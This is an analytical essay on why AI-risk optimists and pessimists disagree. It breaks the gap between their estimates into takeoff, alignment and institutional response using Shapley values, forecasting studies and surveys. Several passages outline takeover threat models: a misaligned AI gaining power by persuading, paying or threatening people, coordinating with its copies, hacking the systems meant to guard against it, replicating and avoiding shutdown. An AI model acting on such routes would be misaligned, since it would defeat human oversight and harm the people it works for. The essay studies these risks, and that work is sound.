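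Carlsmith is also cautious about his own estimates. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. He also worried that the number of premises might influence the answer, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and each extra premise lowers the product. So he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was still about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

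The division of the gap depends on which optimist is compared with Carlsmith. A dozen other reviewers of the argument gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewer with the lowest estimate gave the alignment premise a 0.1% chance and a permanent loss of control 0.5%. Alignment accounts for 48% of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, and loss of control accounts for 35%. Optimists can reach low estimates for quite different reasons, so evidence that would change one optimist's estimate might not change another's.

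### An invented optimist and pessimist

No published pair of estimates cleanly separates takeoff speed, alignment and institutional response, so the rest of the arithmetic uses estimates from hypothetical people. It assumes that a catastrophe from misalignment requires a fast takeoff, misaligned goals and a failed response. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

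| | Pessimist | Optimist | Ratio | Share by logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 24% |
| Misaligned goals | 0.5 | 0.03 | 16.7 | 54% |
| Failed response | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 21% |
| Misalignment route | 21% | 0.12% | 175 | 100% |

Alignment has the largest share of the gap because the invented figures differ most there. Someone who modeled the optimist on the superforecasters would choose a smaller ratio for alignment and a larger one for the response. The example shows how a gap behaves when the disagreements multiply, whichever is largest.

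Logarithms explain why one estimate is 175 times the other. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may care more about the difference in percentage points, which is 20.9, and that is harder to divide. Suppose we start with the optimist's three figures and replace them one at a time with the pessimist's. If we change alignment first, the risk rises from 0.12% to

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%

which adds 1.9 points. If we change alignment last, takeoff and response already have the pessimist's values, and the risk rises from 1.3% to 21%. The same disagreement now adds 19.7 points.

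Neither figure is the true contribution of alignment, because the harm from misaligned goals depends on the other two disagreements. The harm is small if takeoff is slow and institutions respond well, and large if takeoff is fast and institutions respond badly. The three disagreements can be taken in six orders, and each order divides the gap differently.

| Order of changes | Takeoff | Alignment | Response |
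|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, alignment, response | 0.3 | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| Takeoff, response, alignment | 0.3 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Alignment, takeoff, response | 5.0 | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Alignment, response, takeoff | 15.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Response, takeoff, alignment | 0.9 | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| Response, alignment, takeoff | 15.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of all six | 6.1 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. It gives every order equal weight, and the three contributions always add up to the whole gap. Alignment accounts for 44% of the difference in points, takeoff for 29% and response for 27%.

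The table also helps explain why an optimist and a pessimist can argue without agreeing on what they disagree about. Both can correctly calculate how much a question matters and get different answers, because they start from opposite sets of views. If the pessimist adopted only the optimist's view of alignment, her estimate would fall by 19.7 points, or 95% of the gap. Adopting only his view of takeoff would remove 72% of the gap, and adopting only his view of the response would remove 67%, so each question seems to her to account for most of the dispute. If the optimist adopted just one of her views, his estimate would rise by 1.9 points for alignment, 0.3 for takeoff or 0.2 for response, so none of the questions looks decisive to him.

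This is a reason to distrust statements such as "alignment explains 95% of the disagreement". Someone could make nearly as strong a case for takeoff or response, and the three percentages would add up to more than 200.

The Shapley value also has a weakness, because it depends on how we draw up the list. If we merged takeoff and response into a single question about whether people would have the time and ability to react, there would be only two orders to average, and alignment's contribution would rise from 9.2 points to 10.8 even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Alignment's share by logarithms would stay at 54% however we grouped the other two. Logarithms are therefore safer for comparing lists of different lengths, but they don't measure how many points of risk a disagreement accounts for.

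The example also leaves out catastrophes that follow a slow takeoff. Carlsmith thinks these are possible because society might watch failures get worse for years without solving the underlying problem, particularly if safer systems cost more or do less than risky ones. Suppose the pessimist gives a 20% chance of a failed response when takeoff is slow. That adds 3 points to her estimate, for a total of 24%. Adopting the optimist's view of takeoff would then lower her estimate by 10 points instead of 15, because a slow takeoff would still carry some risk. Agreement about takeoff speed would reassure her even less if she thought gradual failures were more likely.

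### Adding biology and cyberattacks

Now give the same two people a biological route, which the pessimist puts at 2% and the optimist at 0.2%, and a direct cyber route, at 1% and 0.1%. The cyber route counts only catastrophes in which a cyberattack does the final harm. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance of avoiding all three:

Pessimist: 1 − (0.79 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 23.4%

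Optimist: 1 − (0.9988 × 0.998 × 0.999) = 0.4%

The pessimist's total is slightly below the 24% she would get by adding the routes' probabilities, because addition counts some futures twice. The gap between the two people is 22.9 points. Averaging over every possible order of the five disagreements divides the gap as follows.

| Disagreement | Points of the gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 9.1 | 39% |
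| Takeoff speed | 6.0 | 26% |
| Institutional reliability | 5.4 | 24% |
| Biology | 1.7 | 7% |
| Direct cyber route | 0.8 | 4% |

The pessimist's estimate is ten times the optimist's for both biology and cyber, but the estimates are so small that these routes account for little of the gap in points. Besides biological uplift, the biology row includes any disagreement about how many attackers would try and whether an epidemic could kill everyone.

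If defenders win and both people put the risk from the direct cyber route at 0.1%, the pessimist's total falls to 22.7%, the optimist's doesn't change, and about 97% of the gap remains. The figure they agree on hardly matters, since 96% would remain if they both chose 1%.

Agreeing that attackers had won could leave the pessimist and the optimist slightly further apart, because they might still disagree about what that meant for AI risk. If she raised her estimate for the cyber route to 3% and he raised his to 0.2%, the overall gap would grow from 22.9 percentage points to 24.4.

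It is a coincidence that the figure is 97% both here and in the survey of participants. The survey's figure comes from removing all human misuse, while the example's comes from numbers chosen for illustration. But both are high because pessimists put most of their probability on AI itself, so removing a human attacker leaves most of their estimate in place.

### When cyber defense changes the response

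So far, the calculation has assumed that computer security has no effect on the misalignment route. That is probably wrong, because secure networks could help people contain a misaligned system or keep a pause from failing. Suppose the pessimist believes that a win for defenders would halve the chance of a failed response, from 0.6 to 0.3. Her misalignment route becomes

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%

With the direct cyber route at 0.1%, her total is now 12.4%. Settling the cyber question has shrunk the gap by nearly half, from 22.9 points to 12.0. The direct effect removed only 3% of the gap. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the indirect effect.

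| Chance of a failed response if defenders win | Misalignment route | Pessimist's total | Share of the original gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no indirect effect) | 21% | 22.7% | 97% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 19.2% | 82% |
| 40% | 14% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 30% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 52% |

Every ten-point reduction in the chance of a failed response removes about another 15% of the original gap. A two-point reduction, from 60% to 58%, would matter as much as the whole direct cyber route. How much computer security matters to this pessimist therefore depends much less on whether hackers could destroy civilization than on whether better security would help people stop a misaligned AI.

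Halving any one of three numbers that are multiplied together halves the product. New information that changes the estimate of institutional reliability can therefore have a large effect, even though that factor accounts for less of the gap than alignment does.

Some participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasting study gave reasons to expect a substantial indirect effect. James, an optimist, compared future safeguards to an immune system, in which some AI systems would hunt for misaligned ones and others would check the hunters. This would work much better if a misaligned AI couldn't hack the systems guarding against it. When asked for the optimists' best arguments, Stella, a pessimist, suggested that even a superintelligent AI might fail to break into military computers if many AI systems nearly as capable had an interest in stopping it. The study's cyber question couldn't measure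 how much either argument depended on secure computers.

There are also good reasons to think that halving is too generous. Carlsmith lists many ways for a misaligned system to gain power without breaking into anything. It could pay, persuade or threaten people, make them promises, influence politics, develop new technology or coordinate with copies of itself. It could even gain power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. Good security would block few of these. Preventing theft would also strengthen only one of the five steps in an institutional response. If secure networks did no more than that, most of the gap would remain.

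The pessimist's beliefs also have to be consistent. Her present figure of 60% for a failed response already averages over the ways the cyber contest might turn out. If she thinks defenders and attackers are equally likely to win, and expects a 30% chance of failure when defenders do, she must expect a 90% chance when attackers do:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

She can't be very confident that defenders will win and also believe that their victory would halve the chance of failure. Even if failure were certain whenever attackers won, her average would reach 60% only if she gave defenders at most a 57% chance of winning. A pessimist who is already fairly sure that defenders will win has included most of the effect of their victory in her estimate.

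If attackers won, this pessimist's misalignment route would rise to 31.5%. If her direct cyber route also rose to 1.9%, which keeps its average at 1%, her total would be about 34%. By the forecasting study's measure, the value to her of learning the cyber balance would be about 6% of the maximum possible, compared with 5.3% for the median pessimist's best question. The study's value of zero for its cyberattack question doesn't rule out people with these beliefs, because that question covered a much narrower event.

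Whether to expect the gap to narrow depends on how likely each outcome is. If the optimist's estimate hardly moves, the gap will be 12.0 points if defenders win and 33.7 if attackers do. The pessimist thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so her expected gap is 22.9 points, and she has no reason to expect it to narrow. If the optimist is 90% sure that defenders will win, he should expect the gap to shrink to about 14 points.

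## Disagreements about evidence, time horizon and the meaning of catastrophe

One assumption may lie behind a person's views on alignment, takeoff, institutions and biology, although dividing the gap in risk estimates among these topics treats those views as separate. Someone who expects the world to change slowly and people to solve most problems has a reason to give low risk estimates on all four before looking at any evidence about AI. News about a single question, including whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cybersecurity, might then barely change that person's overall estimate.

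### Where each side starts

Rosenberg and colleagues saw signs in their forecasting study that optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree about which side has the burden of proof. The optimists tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades look very unlikely. The pessimists started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the optimists thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the pessimists thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

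Neither starting point fits AI very well. Most technologies have spread slowly, but none could take over the work of inventing its own successor. The extinct mammals didn't design humans or choose which human behavior to reward. Blake, an optimist, also pointed out that nobody has tried to kill every cockroach, even though people dislike them. Teshi, a pessimist, made a version of the comparison that doesn't assume hostility. Humans now shape most of the planet's surface for their own purposes, and other mammals have to live with the result.

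The two sides also treated long arguments differently. Many optimists reasoned that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong, and that such chains usually break somewhere. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. In "default-failure" reasoning, humanity survives only if a long chain of things goes right. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of going well. If a catastrophe requires all five to go badly, its probability is

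0.3⁵ = 0.24%

If one bad step is enough, its probability is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Two people could agree about every step and still disagree almost completely about the outcome, because they disagree about whether people can recover from a single failure. That disagreement is about AI and institutions, and not only a matter of temperament. Recovery may also be possible after a failure at some steps but not at others. People can recover from an AI that breaks into a company, but perhaps not from one that has gained control of an army.

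### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for the optimists was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI would rise from about 0.4% to at least 5%. Its information value was 1.15% of the maximum for the median optimist and 0.43% for the median pessimist. The question of whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own estimates had an information value of 2.43% of the maximum for the median pessimist and zero for the median optimist.

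Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected to be persuaded by anything that could persuade people whose reasoning they trusted, not that they planned to copy their peers. Gus, an optimist, said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me". They hadn't already convinced him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds, though he said it would depend on their reasons.

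This suggests that the two sides disagree about both AI and who reasons well. But the scores reflect more than trust, because the two questions describe changes of very different sizes. Superforecasters would have to raise their median estimate more than twelvefold, while alignment researchers would only have to halve theirs.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Some of the gap depends on which event people are asked to forecast and by what date. Rosenberg and colleagues also collected forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, which included extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

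| Outcome and period | Median pessimist | Median optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe before 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The pessimists' estimate is about 170 times the optimists' in the first row, 4.6 times in the second and 1.3 times in the last. In percentage points, though, the gap for the period before 2100 grows from about 20 to 27 under the wider definition, and the gap is smaller, at 10, only for the longer period.

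The two sides agree less about the next thousand years than they appear to in the last row, since at least three-quarters of the pessimists gave a total above the optimists' median of 30%. They were also thinking of different events. Extinction makes up a large part of the pessimists' 35% before 2100 but almost none of the optimists' 7.6%, most of which comes from disasters that humanity survives. The median optimist gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100, compared with the median pessimist's 2%.

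The two sides also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The optimists' median date was 2450, and the other side's was 2045. Three of the 11 optimists answered "never", and some participants didn't regard displacement as a bad thing. Yet both sides thought AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically important thinking by 2100. The optimists expected displacement to come long after that because some important tasks would still need people, machines would be slow to match human physical skills, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. James, an optimist, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

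An optimist like James has a low estimate partly because the question covers only the years up to 2100. If AI advances much faster than he expected, he should raise his estimate, even if his general outlook stays the same.

People can also mean different things by a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides a total of 1 among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance. He imagines a die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as one in three, but it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the three faces you haven't seen.

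Lohn converts these quantities into a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put the evidence for it at 0.0005. The optimist puts the evidence against it at 0.4995, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The pessimist puts the evidence against it at 0.0015 and treats the rest as ignorance, which gives 25%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 250 even though they agree on the evidence for catastrophe.

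This possibility has not been shown to apply to the participants, and Lohn thinks their arguments point to real differences in what they believed. Another reason to doubt that many pessimists were in this position is that a person with so little evidence either way would change her estimate very easily. If this pessimist found 0.01 more evidence against a catastrophe, her estimate would fall from 25% to about 4%. The median pessimist's estimate fell only from 25% to 20% after eight weeks of argument.

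### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare people who may never have met, whereas the forecasting study needed both sides to spend weeks together. They analyzed nearly all of the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often features AI researchers and executives.

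Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's effects and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and produced the final version. The models labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible.

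For those pairs, the models identified clashing premises and checked whether each clash would disappear if the two guests resolved another. They classified the clashes that would remain as root disagreements.

| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the mix of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
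| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The guests disagreed about facts only half as often as one would expect from how much they discussed them. They disagreed much more about what causes what and what will happen. When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to arguments about AI companions, value judgments accounted for about a third of the disagreements, so the small share for values among the guests doesn't simply mean that the method can't detect them.

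They also compared LeCun with Yampolskiy. LeCun had concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy had concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes, three of them roots:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
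- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop the ones that go wrong (a causal claim)
- whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance (labeled a fact)

Yampolskiy and LeCun both treat extinction as unacceptable. The second and third roots of their disagreement depend on Yampolskiy's claim that an existential mistake can't be reversed, and so on whether one failure is enough for catastrophe. He contrasts such mistakes with cybersecurity failures, which people can recover from. Learning whether hackers or defenders usually win would therefore barely affect his argument. A win for defenders would support LeCun's idea that good AI systems could stop bad ones, but Yampolskiy could answer that the good systems would have to succeed every time.

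The first root disagreement is less convincing. Yampolskiy predicts that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and encounter malicious people. He doesn't say how fast this will happen, so he could accept gradual progress and still expect control to fail in the end. The models attributed the other four clashes to this one, so misreading it would affect most of the comparison.

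Two doctoral students checked 200 of the models' chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But the students compared the chains with summaries the same models had written, not with the interviews, so they would not have noticed if a summary misrepresented a guest. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models decided which premises clashed and which clashes were roots. About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions rested partly on unstated premises that the models inferred. Because one host chose the guests, the percentages describe arguments on his show, not among AI experts in general.

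The labels also do not cover disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this, and classified the few such cases they had to resolve by hand as disagreements about values. Their method could therefore miss the kind of disagreement that appeared in the forecasting study. But they also found that, after allowing for topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values, which counts against a sharp difference in reasoning styles. Pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion, averaging 5.85 compared with 5.47 for optimists.

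### Familiarity with the arguments

Two more survey results fit Field's view that many optimists don't know the safety literature. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% thought that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term.

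Safety researchers could account for much of the first difference. They made up 9% of the sample, and 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well. If all the safety researchers were in that 23% and none of them thought we could always turn AI off, then about 25% of the others in that group thought we could. Safety researchers also tend to choose that work because they are already worried. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey.

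A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past this part, and five minutes of reading does little to make up for a lack of knowledge.

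A longer event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and newcomers to the subject were particularly likely to shift. Soares also co-wrote the book, the audience had chosen to come, and a survey after a talk can't show whether the change lasts. Still, the result suggests that arguments can influence people who haven't yet settled on a view. The optimists in the forecasting study already knew the pessimists' case well, so unfamiliarity can't be why they remained unconvinced.

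Field also found that people's beliefs about AI correlated with whether and when they wanted it built. On the five-point scale, agreement that we can always turn AI off averaged 3.4 among people who wanted to build human-level AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. People who think AI is controllable have good reason to want it sooner, but wanting it may also make that belief easier to hold.

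### How far evidence could narrow the gap

One way to judge starting assumptions is by the forecasts they produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

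On the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Assuming slow change therefore worked well in general but not for AI. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimates to trust. Rosenberg and colleagues add that most research on forecasting skill covers predictions less than two years ahead, and that no evidence shows anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

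Evidence can still change the mind of someone with a strong starting assumption, but it takes more of it. The median optimist said his estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown. That multiplies his odds by about ten. A second, independent finding of the same strength would take him to about 9%, and a third to about 50%, well above the median pessimist's estimate. In practice he would need more than three findings to reach 50%, because one advance in AI could produce several at once, and those wouldn't be independent.

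Several results also suggest that people judge the specific questions partly on their merits. Forecasters revised their estimates of biological risk after the laboratory trial with novices. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument were more pessimistic than he was about alignment but far more optimistic about keeping control, a combination that is hard to explain by one general attitude to AI. In the forecasting study, evidence should narrow the disagreement between some pairs much more than it does for the median pair. Riley, a pessimist, put the risk at 30%, and Flint, an optimist, put it at 1.1%. Answering the question about dangerous abilities should remove 23% of their disagreement.

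Starting assumptions probably determine how far apart people begin and which evidence surprises them, while the specific questions determine what could bring them closer. Evidence should help most where researchers can repeat an experiment or measure a trend, as with novices in a laboratory or the pace of AI research. It will help least with whether a single failure could be final. Humanity has survived every failure that people have studied, which an optimist can count as evidence that it recovers from failures. A pessimist can reply that none of those failures involved an AI strong enough to prevent recovery.
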